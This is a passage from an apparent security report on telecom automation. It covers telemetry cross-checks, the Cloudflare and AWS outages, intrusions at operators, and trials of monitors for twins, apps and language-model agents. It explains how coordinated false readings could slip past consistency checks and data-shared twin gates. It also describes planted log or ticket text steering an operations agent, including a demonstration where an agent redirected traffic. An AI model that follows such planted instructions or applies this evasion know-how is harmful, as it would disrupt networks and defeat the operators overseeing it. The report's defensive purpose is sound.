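The outages are strong evidence of the harm an intruder could cause. If a third of the capacity is missing from its map, a controller responds the same way whether a race condition or an intruder removed it. An intruder could also time the change for the busiest hour of the week. But the outage figures don't measure how often intruders get into a position to do this.

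CrossCheck should also help against some attackers. An insider with write access to the demand database could double every figure or delete a tenth of the recorded traffic. Access controls would allow the change, but CrossCheck would compare the database with counters that the insider can't reach, and it should raise an alarm as it did for the bug.

A more careful insider would falsify less. In a network of 1,000 links, roughly the size of Google's, about 750 links pass the comparison in an ordinary period, and the alarm sounds when the number falls to 714. An attacker can make about 35 of those links fail without triggering the alarm. In an example from Krentsel and colleagues, one entry in the demand table affects 40 counters, or about 20 links. A false figure for a single large flow could fit within the margin, though the margin shrinks when the network is noisy, and the attacker might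 not know how much is left.

Krentsel and colleagues prove that false alarms and missed errors both become exponentially rarer as a network grows, assuming that mismatches on different links are independent. This result is reassuring for bugs that damage many entries. But a false entry that an attacker plants for one flow affects a smaller share of the links in a larger network, so it becomes easier to hide.

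Some false demand tables predict the same link loads as the true one. In an appendix, Krentsel and colleagues describe a network in which A sends 100 units to D and B sends 100 to E. If the table instead lists A to E and B to D, the predicted load on every link is unchanged, so comparing link loads can't reveal the swap. They present this as a limit on reconstructing demand from counters. An attacker could use such a swap to make the controller plan for traffic that doesn't exist. The predicted and measured loads would probably differ only after the controller had changed the routes.

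Attackers who control routers are a different problem, because CrossCheck needs most of its estimates to be correct. Krentsel and colleagues prove that it will always repair the counters on any one link, even if both are wrong, as long as the demand table, the paths and all the other counters are correct. CrossCheck should therefore correct a false counter from a single compromised router on a link to an uncompromised neighbour. But if an attacker falsifies both counters on a link and changes the demand table to agree with them, the false value has a weight of 3 and the correct balances have at most 2. CrossCheck would accept the false load and then find that it matched the false demand. An attacker who did this on every link of a path would achieve the coordinated falsification that the theory of residual checks proves undetectable.

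The evidence that signals fail independently also comes from accidents. In five years of major outages, Krentsel and colleagues found no case in which bugs affected more than one of the three classes of signal (link status, counters and forwarding entries) at once, because different parts of the router produce them. But an intruder who controls the router's operating system could presumably alter all three.

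The simulations of corrupted telemetry don't fill the gap either. Their "correlated" failures affect all the counters on one router, but the errors aren't coordinated across routers. Zeroed counters come closest to coordinated errors, since zeros at both ends of a link agree, and the team found them harder to repair than scaled ones. CrossCheck still detected every table with 10% of demand missing when the telemetry was also corrupted, but this was because random errors make even more comparisons fail. An attacker would choose errors that make the failing comparisons pass.

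An attacker could also exploit false alarms. In the 2024 paper, Krentsel and colleagues suggest that a checker might reject a suspicious input and fall back on the previous one, or call an engineer. If an intruder could corrupt enough counters to make accurate inputs look wrong, the automatic fallback would leave the controller working from an old map. Calling an engineer is slower but avoids this problem.

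WATCHERS, an earlier protocol for finding routers that secretly discard traffic, had the same difficulty. It too relied on the rule that what enters a router must leave it. *Using Conservation of Flow as a Security Mechanism in Network Protocols* (Hughes, Aura and Bishop, 2000) showed that an attacker could defeat WATCHERS because it did not properly verify the assumptions behind the rule. In *Fatih*, Mızrak, Cheng and colleagues call packet counts a "fragile" basis for detection, since a malicious router can invent packets to make the totals match. Their threat model allows for several compromised routers in a row.

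Mızrak and colleagues also describe a stronger check, in which routers compare short fingerprints of the packets themselves. Invented packets have the wrong fingerprints, so matching the totals is no longer enough to pass. However, the routers must compute a fingerprint for every packet, which is a heavy burden on a backbone. CrossCheck has more independent sources than WATCHERS had, including the servers' demand figures, and would be harder to fool. Google could measure how much harder, without risk to its network, by replaying its stored snapshots with false readings chosen to agree with one another.

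## Case reports of outages spread by automation and of intrusions at operators

In late 2025, Cloudflare and Amazon Web Services each had a large outage in which automation spread or worsened a single error. Neither outage involved an attacker, so they show only how much damage someone could do with the right access. Investigations of break-ins at telecom operators help show whether attackers can get such access.

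### An oversized file at Cloudflare

Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors, delivering pages and blocking attacks. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score every request, which helps customers tell bots from people. A "feature file" lists the traits the model uses. A database query generates this file every five minutes, and automation sends it to all the company's machines. Cloudflare updates the file so often because bot operators keep changing their tactics.

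On 18 November 2025, engineers changed a database's access permissions, as Cloudflare (2025) recounts in its post-mortem. They meant to improve security, but the change exposed a second set of table descriptions to the query, which began to list features more than once. The traffic software had room for 200 features, far more than the 60 or so in use. The new file exceeded even that limit, and the software crashed when it loaded the file. (Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size. Doubling 60 features gives only 120, so the growth was presumably larger.)

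Visitors to Cloudflare customers' sites began to see error pages within 15 minutes of the change. The outage was Cloudflare's worst since 2019. It affected X, OpenAI, Anthropic and many others, according to ThousandEyes, Cisco's internet-monitoring service.

Customers on an older version of the software saw no error pages, but that version gave every request a score of zero, so a site that blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors. An attacker might well prefer this failure to the crash, because the software kept running on meaningless scores.

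The cause was hard to find, partly because the network kept failing and recovering for a while. Engineers were still rolling out the permission change across the database, so the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. The team suspected a huge denial-of-service attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, went down at the same time by coincidence, and some of the team took this as a sign that an attacker was targeting both. The main outage ended only when engineers stopped the automatic updates and sent out an old copy of the file.

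### An empty address record at AWS

Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a longer outage a month earlier, on 19 and 20 October. It began in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into machines' numeric addresses. AWS uses automation to keep the DNS records for DynamoDB, a database service, pointing at working machines. One program, the Planner, regularly plans which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run in separate groups of data centres and apply the plans.

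In AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the company explains how these programs emptied the record for DynamoDB's main address in Northern Virginia:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays while applying it.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then.
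4. The second Enactor's clean-up routine deleted the old plan, which removed every machine's address from the record.

This was a race condition, like the bug that hid a third of Google's network from its controller. The deletion also stopped the automation from applying any later plan, so engineers had to correct the record by hand.

Correcting it did not end the outage. Many other AWS services store data in DynamoDB, including the system that manages the physical servers behind EC2, AWS's virtual-server service. That system had lost its connections to many servers and tried to renew them all. The renewals took so long that they timed out before finishing, and each failure added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited incoming requests and restarted parts of the system.

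New virtual servers could then start, but a backlog delayed their network settings. Automatic health checks tested some of these servers before their settings arrived, so the results alternated between failure and success. Other automation then took working equipment out of service, much as Google's automation had drained healthy links because of a flickering counter. Engineers had to switch off this response to restore the capacity.

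The disruption affected far more than AWS's direct customers. According to heise online's *AWS Outage*, it interrupted Amazon's video and music streaming and disabled the messaging service Signal for hours.

### Fast updates, weak checks and slow repairs

The table compares the two outages, with times counted from the first failures.

| Stage | Cloudflare | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers identified the cause | 2 hours 17 minutes | 50 minutes |
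| Engineers replaced the file or restored the record | 3 hours 10 minutes | 2 hours 37 minutes |
| Main services had all recovered | 5 hours 46 minutes | 14 hours 32 minutes |

AWS engineers found and fixed the original error faster, but the whole outage lasted more than twice as long. An operator that detects a false input within an hour could still face a long recovery if other systems have already acted on it.

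At both companies, automation could replace good data everywhere it mattered before anyone looked at the new data. Cloudflare sent each file to its whole network. AWS's error was in a single region, where running three Enactors protected against a failed machine but not against a wrong value, because all three wrote to the same record.

Both companies had a check. Cloudflare's software enforced a size limit, but it crashed when a file exceeded the limit instead of falling back on the previous file. AWS's Enactor compared the ages of two plans only once, at the start. Cloudflare now intends to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks customer data, and AWS promised extra protection against incorrect plans.

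Such checks would probably stop a repeat of these accidents, but they would do less against an attacker, who could submit a file of normal size with misleading contents. AWS's customer support site had a similar weakness. AWS had designed it to bypass an account-data system if that system failed to respond properly. During the outage, the system returned invalid data, which did not trigger the bypass, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

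Failed systems also hindered repairs. AWS had to restore some internal tools before its engineers could make further progress. Most Cloudflare customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page relied on a service that had failed. Cloudflare's debugging software used so much computing power to record the errors that it slowed the network further.

AWS plans to limit how much capacity a single load balancer, which spreads requests across servers, can remove when health checks fail. This should reduce the damage whether a bug or an intruder causes the failures. A network operator could similarly limit how many cells a power-saving app may switch off at once.

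Cloudflare's outage is better evidence than AWS's that one bad input can spread widely, because the file was an input to a machine-learning model and nothing else had to go wrong. AWS's outage came from a timing error within the automation, which is closer to a corrupted command than to false telemetry. Neither outage involved a network twin or a language-model agent. Companies tend to publish long post-mortems only after exceptional failures, so these two reports can't show how common the problem is. The best available figure still comes from Google's network, where wrong inputs caused more than a third of major outages.

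### What intruders have reached inside operators

An outside attacker would usually need access to an operator's internal systems to cause such an error on purpose, and several groups have gained that access.

The widest known campaign is Salt Typhoon, the industry's name for a set of intrusions linked to China. In August 2025, security agencies from 13 countries, including the NSA, CISA and FBI, described it in *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025). The intruders have been active since at least 2021 and mainly target the large backbone routers of major telecom providers and the routers at the edges of those networks. They have reached organisations in more than 80 countries, according to ITPro's *FBI warns 'indiscriminate' Salt Typhoon hacking campaign has hit organizations*. The agencies had seen the intruders exploit published software flaws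 that operators had not fixed, but no previously unknown ones.

Several of their methods would also suit someone who wanted to mislead a controller:

- They changed router configurations and routing tables, in some cases to send traffic through their own equipment.
- They used the passwords of automation software, such as programs that back up configurations, to find and enter more devices.
- They sought network diagrams, equipment inventories and device settings.
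- They used the operator's own monitoring tools to watch for configuration changes.
- They deleted logs or stopped routers from sending them to central servers.

The diagrams and routing tables would also help an intruder who controls routers choose which traffic counters to falsify together. But the agencies say the intruders used this access for espionage, collecting communications and tracking people, and spies have good reason to keep the network running well.

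Intruders stayed in the internal network of SK Telecom, a major South Korean operator, for more than three and a half years. They entered in August 2021 and put malware on a customer authentication system in June 2022, according to the privacy regulator's timeline in TelecomTV's *SK Telecom fined, slammed by regulator over data breach*. On 18 April 2025, they took data, including authentication keys, from the home subscriber server, the database that authenticates phones when they join the network. U.S. Forces Korea warned its personnel that a criminal could use the keys to clone a SIM card.

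The regulator blamed a lack of basic security. Asia Business Daily reported that SK Telecom had not properly separated its internet, management and core networks, and had left an unnecessary connection between management servers and the subscriber database. Operators generally configure equipment and collect performance data over a management network, so an intruder there could be close to the data a twin needs. The subscriber database doesn't decide how traffic is routed or which cells stay on, so the theft shows that intruders reached the core of the network but not that they reached the systems that make those decisions.

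An outsider may be able to get into an operator's network without breaking into a server. South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC, found that rogue small base stations had access to the internal network of another operator, KT, for nearly a year. That finding makes the fake base stations in the Milan forecasting simulation somewhat more plausible, although such a station would still have to get into the model's training.

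The most destructive case is the attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, on 12 December 2023, which wiped thousands of virtual servers and computers. In a Reuters interview carried by Insurance Journal (2024), Illia Vitiuk, the head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, said the attack had "completely destroyed the core of a telecoms operator". About 24 million subscribers lost service, some cash machines stopped working, and air-raid sirens malfunctioned in some regions. Vitiuk was "pretty sure" that the attackers were Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence. They had been in Kyivstar's systems since at least May and had probably had full access since November.

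Attackers are also automating break-ins. In *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a notice dated 5 December, the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. It used "super intelligence" to mean AI, as a presidential order requires, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). The notice concerns attackers who use AI to find and exploit weaknesses faster, and it gives no example of attackers misleading a telecom operator's own AI.

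The FBI warns that attackers can hide instructions in customer tickets and other outside text that a company's AI tools read. It advises companies to design these tools so that they cannot change system settings without human approval. It also advises companies to revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected systems automatically, and have staff review this afterwards, because AI-enabled attacks move too fast for people to keep up.

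These two recommendations conflict for an agent that reads logs and can also isolate equipment. A real attack can spread while the agent waits for approval, but if it acts at once, planted text could make it disconnect a healthy router. An operator could reduce the conflict by assigning urgent isolation to a separate program that reads no outside text and can remove only a limited amount of equipment. False measurements could still trigger that program, as the failed health checks at AWS triggered automatic removals without an attacker.

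### No confirmed attack on a network twin or agent

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker misleading a network twin or an operator's network agent. *The firewall blocked the attack* (Churchill, 2026) describes the nearest event, a demonstration at the DEF CON security conference in August in which planted log text made an AI agent redirect a company's web and email traffic.

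After a run of major technology outages in November 2026, the US government and the affected companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

The simplest explanation for the lack of reported cases is that there have been none. Few operators let twins or agents change live networks without approval, and those that do started recently, so attackers have had few targets and little time. But a real case could also go unrecognised in several ways.

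Engineers usually have good reason to suspect a fault first. Big outages are almost never cyberattacks, according to Whittaker (2026) in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*. Investigators who find a wrong forecast or a missing link may therefore blame a bug and stop there. Cloudflare's engineers made the opposite mistake and suspected an attack when they had a fault. Faults and attacks produce much the same symptoms, so investigators need evidence of who changed the data and when.

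SC Media's *Almost 27M SK Telecom SIM records compromised* reported that investigators could not determine whether data had leaked between June 2022 and December 2024 because logs for that period were missing. If someone had altered telemetry during that time, there might be no way to tell now. Even complete access logs might not be enough to reconstruct a twin's bad decision. Investigators would also need the measurements as they arrived, the version of the model in use and an independent record of the traffic. For an agent, they would need the exact text it read.

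Victims may also keep attacks quiet. In the same interview, Vitiuk said Sandworm had broken into another Ukrainian operator about a year before the Kyivstar attack. No one had reported that intrusion publicly, and he declined to name the company. An operator that suffered a few hours of congestion would have even less reason to publish the details.

The public record is therefore a poor basis for estimating how often such attacks happen. That doesn't make hidden attacks likely, since missing logs are as consistent with no intrusion as with a careful intruder.

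### Would an intruder bother with manipulation?

The Kyivstar attack suggests that intruders who control an operator's servers may not need to manipulate its models, because they can erase the servers instead. They do not have to understand the forecasting model, calculate consistent false readings or rely on the controller responding as they hope. The Kyivstar attack cut off 24 million people within hours, while the most damaging experiments on radio apps slowed down a few emulated cells.

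The objection is right for an intruder with full access who wants immediate and visible damage. Vitiuk believed the Kyivstar attackers wanted to cause psychological harm as well as gather intelligence, and a group that his agency links to Sandworm publicly claimed responsibility. Subtle congestion would not have served the psychological aim.

Other attackers may want to avoid attention. Wiping thousands of machines tells the operator at once that it has an intruder. Kyivstar called in the security service, which helped it restore its systems and repel further attacks. The attackers also lost a source of intelligence that had probably let them locate phones and intercept text messages. An intruder who made the network fail in ways that looked like ordinary faults might keep that access. (Wiping does hide some things. It made the Kyivstar investigation harder, and when Vitiuk spoke, two weeks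 later, his team still didn't know how the attackers had got in.)

Manipulation could also last longer than an outage. Kyivstar's subscribers were without voice and data for two days, according to The Record, and the company had restored all services by 20 December. A 2% loss of service over 100 days would add up to as many lost hours as a two-day total outage. The total outage would still be far worse for most customers, because people can usually put up with slightly slower connections but can't call an ambulance without a signal.

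The evidence that manipulation would last is also rather weak. Intruders stayed hidden in SK Telecom's network for years, but they were copying data, which customers don't notice. An attacker who kept degrading the service would give engineers a reason to keep looking. Even the error that accidentally doubled Google's demand figures, which did not affect live traffic, lasted less than three days.

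The most convincing reply to the objection that sabotage is easier is that some kinds of manipulation need far less access. The Kyivstar attackers spent at least seven months inside the network before they wiped it. An outsider with no password can plant a false diagnosis in a log or a fault ticket, but could not wipe an operator's core network.

The harm such an outsider can do depends on how much authority operators give their automation. Operators can control that authority directly, but keeping every intruder out of a large network has proved very difficult. It still makes sense to fix the basic weaknesses found at SK Telecom first, because an intruder who can get from a management server into the core can steal data or wipe machines whether or not the operator uses AI.

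## Trials of monitoring for models, apps and agents

Operators can't keep every intruder out, so they also need to notice when a model, app or agent starts making bad decisions. Researchers have tried comparing a twin's predictions with the live system, checking apps while they run, recording what an agent read and did, and testing each change before it takes effect. Nearly all of these trials ran in simulations or emulated networks, and the most detailed results on twins come from other industries.

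### Comparing the twin with the live network

A twin that predicts each measurement can also serve as a monitor. If it predicts 60 Gbps on the northern fibre route and the counter reads 40, the gap indicates a problem but not its cause. The counter may be faulty, an attacker may be falsifying its readings, or the twin may be out of date. In mobile networks, the cause may also be heavy rain, which weakens the microwave links that serve many base stations. An operator that mistakes an attack for a worn part will send a technician while the attack continues.

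Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed (2026), in *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins*, tested whether a twin can help tell these three causes apart. They simulated four oil wells with 15 instruments and used no field data. Their twin relies on physical rules, for example that the flows from the wells must add up to the flow in the pipe they share. A classifier infers the cause from which rules fail and in what pattern. A worn instrument usually breaks only the rules that involve it, while heat and dust disturb several instruments as the weather changes. An attacker who controls a gateway tends to alter several of the instruments connected to it.

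| Cause | Detected | Median delay | Correct cause at the alarm | Correct cause six hours later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty instrument | 91% | 7.3 hours | 74% | 79% |
| Weather | 96% | 8.2 hours | 81% | 86% |
| Attack | 100% | 1.7 hours | 42% | 73% |

The system detected attacks quickly but usually misidentified the cause at first. It was much better at identifying the cause after six hours, but a controller that acts every five minutes would go through 72 rounds of decisions in that time. A network might gather evidence faster than the simulated oilfield, which produced readings every ten minutes.

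The team also compared ways of responding, using costs it made up for illustration. Acting on the most likely cause cost about twice as much as treating every alarm as an attack, because it dismissed 58% of real attacks. Sending unclear cases to an analyst cost less than either, and waiting six hours before deciding cost the least. However, the calculation left out the harm an attack does during those six hours. The analyst also had to review 55% of the episodes in which something was wrong, a heavy workload.

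An attacker who knew the twin's rules did much better. This attacker used the oilfield version of coordinated falsification, altering seven instruments together so that the rules still held. The attack escaped detection in 55% of episodes, and the system correctly identified it in only 2%. Aljumaily and colleagues think they detected it in the other 45% mainly because their simulated attacker ignored the time that pipes take to warm up, so a more careful attacker would probably escape more often.

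The monitor also failed when the team moved it unchanged to a second simulated site. It raised about 20 times as many false alarms and labelled every one an attack. Refitting the twin to normal data from the new site fixed this, but the data covered 180 days (60 episodes of three days each), and a telecom network may change its layout many times over that period.

### Checking apps while they run

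Open RAN's signatures show that nobody had altered an app when it started. Attestation is a way to prove that the software is still unaltered while it runs. Alimohammadi, Şahin and colleagues (2026), in *rApp/xApp Attestation*, reviewed eight O-RAN Alliance security documents and found no working mechanism for this in any of them, although several recognise the risk. They built a prototype for xApps, which works as follows:

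1. The RIC sends the xApp a random number.
2. A small component inside the xApp combines this number with the program code in its memory and calculates a hash.
3. The RIC performs the same calculation on a trusted copy of the code.
4. If the two hashes differ, the RIC reports a violation.

The random number changes each time, so a compromised app can't replay an old answer. A check of a 10-megabyte xApp took less than 40 milliseconds and caught both altered and injected code.

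The prototype missed changes outside the executable code. It ignores writable memory because the contents change in normal use. This is a serious limit for apps based on machine learning, because a neural network's parameters are normally data rather than code. An attacker could presumably replace the model and still pass the check. Attestation also can't expose an app that was malicious when the operator approved it. For example, the malicious app in the experiments by Gajjar and colleagues would match its trusted copy exactly.

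*Closing the Visibility Gap* (2025) applies attestation to radio units and uses a security chip to protect the keys that sign the evidence, which makes the evidence harder to forge. The evidence covers the unit's configuration and only some of its running state, because recording everything would slow the radio too much.

Other checks monitor what apps and base stations do. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework* describes a pipeline that ran on a RIC connected to an emulated radio network. A filter searches incoming messages for the signatures of 100 known attacks. One xApp then checks each phone's measurements for signs of falsification and stores those that pass. Another xApp uses the stored measurements to find misbehaving cells, which switch a radio unit on and off so often that phones keep moving between cells. Checking the measurements first is sensible, because false ones could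 make a normal cell appear to be misbehaving.

The measurement check caught 98–99% of falsified records and wrongly flagged 0.01–0.02% of genuine ones. The attacker falsified records with the same method used to produce the training examples, as in an earlier test by some of the same researchers. The filter caught every planted signature because it had the full list, but a modified message could evade it. The team measured only delay for the whole pipeline, so it is unclear whether the other checks helped the last app identify misbehaving cells more accurately.

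### Recording what an agent read and did

Attestation is little help with an operations agent, because planted text can change the agent's behaviour without changing its software. Removing outsiders' text from telemetry may prevent some of these attacks. For the rest, investigators need to know what the agent read before it acted.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) assigns the recording of an agent's activity to the program that surrounds the language model. That program gives the model its input text and carries out its commands, so it can record both directly, whereas the model's own account of why it acted may be wrong. The program adds an entry whenever information moves, such as when the agent reads a log, shortens its history to save space, stores a memory or issues a command. Each entry notes where the information came from and how far to trust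 it. It also contains a hash of the previous entry, so editing or deleting an entry later breaks the chain.

If an agent shut the southern fibre route because of a planted diagnosis, a list of commands would show investigators only that it had shut the route. With the fuller record, they could trace the command back to the diagnosis, and the diagnosis to a log field that an outsider had filled in.

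The team tested the idea in 240 runs, half of them with deliberate faults. These included injected instructions with a forged source, a user's restriction lost when the agent shortened its history, and an old approval used twice.

| What the record contained | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Commands only | 16.7% | 0% |
| Standard software tracing | 23.3% | 35.0% |
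| Full record, fixed rules only | 91.7% | 0% |
| Full record, fixed rules and checks by a language model | 98.3% | 0% |

The gap between the first and last rows is wide enough that keeping only a list of commands looks like a poor choice. But the researchers designed the record around the types of failure they later injected, so an attacker with a new method would probably do better than these results suggest. The runs involved general-purpose agents, none of which managed a network. Attackers may also flood the record with entries or use a channel that the program doesn't log, and Shah and Kathrotia count both as unsolved problems.

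*From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026) proposes something similar for networks. Every change would leave a record linking the original request to the evidence, checks, approval, actions and outcome. The design has not been tested, but operators could adopt much of it by extending the change-management records they already keep.

### A twin that must approve each change

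Audit records mostly help after a bad decision, whereas testing a change on a twin could stop the decision from taking effect. *Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Cisco and the Swiss operator Swisscom in which language-model agents work out which devices a proposed change affects, write a test plan and use the twin to compare the network before and after the change. A person then gives final approval. The agents found all the errors in a set of synthetic changes and reconstructions of past incidents, and took six or seven minutes. That is quick enough for planned work but far too slow for an xApp. The evaluation tested faulty changes, but not changes that an attacker had designed to pass the tests.

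*BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets the twin decide without a person. The system was built for industrial plants and tested in emulation, with a simulator based on a water-treatment plant. It keeps changing the network addresses of the plant's equipment so that an intruder can't map the network. Each change risks delaying a control message, which could leave a valve in the wrong position. Before every change, the twin forecasts the plant's water levels and acidity for the next ten seconds. If the forecast, with a margin for error, leaves the safe range, a gate blocks the change and the old addresses stay in place until the next attempt.

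In 50 half-hour runs with the gate, the plant never left its safe range. Without the gate, it left that range eight times. The team acknowledges that 50 runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 5.8% per run. The gate blocked about a tenth of the proposed changes, which slightly weakened the defence. An intruder's probes found a device 14.8% of the time, compared with 12.4% for a similar system without a twin.

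The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't test a much simpler gate, which would allow a change whenever the plant is close to its targets. An address change disturbs the network for a fraction of a second, while a tank takes minutes to fill or drain, so the simple rule might work almost as well. The same question applies to telecom twins. A fixed rule against loading any link above 80% needs no forecast and has no training data for an attacker to poison.

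A twin also becomes a less reliable gate as it falls out of date. When the team gave the twin wrong information about how several pieces of equipment were performing, the plant left its safe range five times in 50 runs.

### When the agent and the twin share false data

Suppose the northern fibre route can carry 100 Gbps and is carrying 90, but an attacker has made its counters report 40. An agent calculates that 60 Gbps is spare and proposes moving 30 Gbps of traffic onto the route. The twin, which takes its data from the same store, predicts a load of 70 Gbps and approves the move, but the real load would be 120 Gbps. The successful simulation could make an engineer more willing to approve the proposal, even though it provides no new evidence about the traffic.

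If an agent accepts a certain kind of false data 10% of the time, and an independent twin also accepts it 10% of the time, both will accept it in 1% of cases. If they always fail together because they read the same false figures, the rate stays at 10%. Operators that describe a twin as a second check should say where its data comes from. In Aether, the agents that write the tests and the tools that run them use the same network map, updated from production telemetry. Sharing a map is convenient for catching engineers' mistakes, but false telemetry could mislead both the agents and the tools.

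Ballast includes a partial remedy. A separate monitor uses the commands sent to a tank's valve and pump to calculate how fast the tank should fill or drain, then compares this with the reported water level. If the twin matches the sensors but the reported level doesn't match the calculation, someone has probably falsified the readings and the twin has learned from them.

The team tested this defence, along with a rule for detecting sudden errors in the twin, by poisoning 10% of the twin's training records. The poisoned twin approved a harmful change in 78.5% of trials without the defence and in 12.1% with it. The exact figures are doubtful because the study reports 100 trials of each kind, which would give whole percentages if each trial either succeeds or fails. The monitor also needs accurate command logs. An attacker who falsifies both the logs and the readings can make the water volumes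 appear to balance.

An independent gate for a telecom network would need several things:

- Measurements from a different source, such as the servers that send the traffic or a separate device that taps the fibre.
- A separate path and database for those measurements, which is how CrossCheck avoids bugs in the controller's own data.
- Separate passwords and permissions, so that one stolen account can't alter both sets of data.
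- A separate training history, if both the agent's forecasts and the twin rely on learned models.

The operator doesn't have to duplicate the whole network. In the fibre example, one trustworthy reading of the northern route would be enough to reject the change. A sensible place to start would be the links and cells where a wrong decision would affect the most customers.

### One real attack among a hundred alarms

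A second source of data will sometimes differ from the first even when there is no attack, and each difference can raise an alarm. A monitor that runs every five minutes makes 105,120 checks a year. If 0.1% of them raise a false alarm, engineers will have to handle about 105 false alarms a year. If there is also one real attack a year and the monitor always catches it, about one alarm in 106, or 0.9%, will be real.

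More than 99% of the alarms would be false, which would encourage engineers to dismiss alarms without looking, a dangerous habit because some would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, from about 0.1% to about 0.001%. Few trials run long enough to measure a rate that low.

Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce false alarms, but by much less than if they struck at random. Two random false alarms in a row would occur about once in ten years, but false alarms often have a cause that lasts longer than five minutes, such as maintenance or a concert. The oilfield system required two consecutive alarms and still raised about ten false ones a year at a single site. At that rate, an operator with 1,000 similar sites would get about 27 a day.

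False-alarm rates per record can be even more misleading. The Open RAN measurement check wrongly flags 0.01% of records, but 50 phones reporting every second produce 4.32 million records a day, so it would wrongly flag 432 of them. That does little harm if the system only discards the suspicious record and uses the next one, but it would be intolerable if every flag disconnected a base station. The acceptable false-alarm rate therefore depends on how the system responds to an alarm.

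### What monitoring costs

The computing overhead in these trials was mostly modest. The Open RAN pipeline delayed measurements by less than 8 milliseconds with 50 phones and less than 80 with 500. These delays fit within a control loop that runs once a second but not within the fastest loops. The audit record for agents typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond per entry, and a thousand entries filled about half a megabyte. Ballast needed more processing power, using 52% of one processor core on average, compared with 12% when the plant had no such defence.

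Security studies usually leave out the energy that defences use. Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, measured it for a defence against poisoned training data. The defence splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their outputs by vote. Each poisoned example can corrupt only one model. Unlike the percentile defence for the Milan twin, this method works without identifying which data is false.

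Training 500 models used over 200 watt-hours more than training 15, an increase of more than 10%. The share of poisoned data made no clear difference to energy use. With more models, each had less data, and accuracy fell from above 80% with 15 models to about 50% with 500, so an operator would have little reason to train 500.

Losada and colleagues used a standard collection of small photographs, not network data. Their energy comparison didn't include a model with no defence, so it shows how much extra energy a more extreme setting uses but not how much the defence adds overall. Even if an operator retrained every day, an extra 200 watt-hours each time would total 73 kilowatt-hours a year, which is trivial for a mobile network. Running 15 models for every prediction could matter more, especially in an app that makes decisions every second.

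Staff time is probably the largest cost. If two engineers spent three hours on each of the 105 false alarms, the false alarms from a single monitor would take 630 working hours a year.

### After an alarm

Researchers have tested detection much more than response. The table separates responses that ran in a trial from those that exist only as proposals.

| Response | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Discard a suspicious measurement | Tested on an emulated radio network |
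| Block an app whose code has changed | Tested on the same network, without measuring the effect on service |
| Keep the current settings when a twin rejects a change | Tested in Ballast's emulated plant |
| Reduce an app's permissions, or quarantine it and admit it again later | Proposed by Alimohammadi and colleagues |
| Return to a fixed configuration after a safety violation | Proposed for Ballast's introduction at a new plant |
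| Limit how many devices one decision can change | Not tested in any of these trials |

Holding changes is the simplest response and gives engineers time to investigate, but it isn't always safe. If a power-saving app has put hundreds of cells to sleep overnight and an alarm freezes its settings at six in the morning, the cells will stay off as people wake up. An operator should decide each app's safe state in advance. For this app, the safe state is to have every cell on, which only wastes electricity. An attacker might also set off alarms to block an urgent repair, so a hold should cover only the affected app or region, and engineers should be able to override it.

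To return a model to a known good state, operators need a copy from before the attack. If an attacker has been slowly shifting the data for 30 days, last night's copy is already corrupt. Operators therefore need several dated copies and an independent measurement to test them against.

Agents are harder to restore than models. Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments in which the server running the model kept temporary data from a cancelled task. This data changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the cancelled text was no longer in the agent's instructions. Rebuilding the data fixed the problem every time, so an operator that rolls back an agent should clear the server's memory as well as the agent's history.

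Limiting how much an app can change reduces the damage from an attack even when every monitor fails. Suppose a power-saving app manages 10,000 cells, makes a decision every 15 minutes and can switch off at most 100 cells each time. If engineers need an hour to notice an attack, the app can switch off about 400 cells before they stop it. Without the limit, it could switch off all 10,000 in one decision. The limit needs to be tighter if the monitor is slow, and a daily limit would stop an attacker from making many small changes.

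A program that the app or agent can't alter, such as the controller, has to enforce the limit, which should apply to the combined changes of all apps. The limit will sometimes delay a large but legitimate repair until a person approves an exception. That delay seems acceptable because the operator can set the limit without predicting how an attacker will get in.
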